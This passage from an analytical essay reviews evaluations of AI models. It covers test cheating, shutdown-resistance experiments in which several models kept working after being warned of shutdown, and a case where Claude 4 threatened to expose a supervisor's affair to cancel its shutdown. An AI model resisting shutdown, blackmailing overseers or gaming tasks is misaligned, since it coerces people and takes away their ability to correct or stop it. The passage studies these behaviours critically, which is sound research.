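Like the toy example's score for the office, this approach doesn't distinguish inability from unwillingness. The cheat may also have taken considerable skill. To find out whether the model could have done the task honestly, the testers would have to remove the flaw and run the task again.

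None of the three treatments evaluates the model against its own goal, and evaluators can't tell from the result whether that goal was a high score or a solved problem. Experiments like those with the invented documents are better suited to that question, though they can't yet distinguish a final goal from a means to one.

### Shutdown tests

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading language models a list of maths problems. According to Thorstad, who reviews the study, the models learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

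Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the experimenters had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that shutting down would do anything except interrupt it. Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the experimenters told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

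Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the shutdown was to erase the models and replace them with a more capable system. A model whose main goal was survival should have resisted more after being told this, so in these cases the models seem more likely to have been trying to finish their work.

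In these tests, a model complied by requesting the next problem after being told that this would shut it down. It ended its own run, which is about as close as the experiments come to a model switching itself off. But this was not strictly self-termination, because anyone could start the same model again, as Lenat did with Eurisko.

Some resistance to shutdown takes planning. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and intended to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Working out who could stop the shutdown, and what might persuade him, took some intelligence. A model trying to get itself shut down could use the same skills to persuade a reluctant supervisor.

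Neither complying with shutdown nor resisting it is a measure of intelligence. Minsky's box switches itself off every time, and a frozen program doesn't respond to requests to close. A change in instructions took GPT-5 from resisting in most runs to never resisting, but it can hardly have changed how intelligent the model was. The three most capable models resisted most often, but that isn't good evidence that resistance reflects intelligence either, since two of them almost always complied once the instructions were clearer.

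How a model's behaviour changes with the circumstances is more informative. GPT-5 kept working when told only to finish the problems, and stopped when also told to allow a shutdown. Ryle would look for this kind of adjustment, but he would want to see much more of it, because a very simple program could also stop whenever its instructions contained the word "shutdown". A better test would vary the wording, the reasons for the shutdown and what would be lost by stopping, and check whether the model's choices still made sense.
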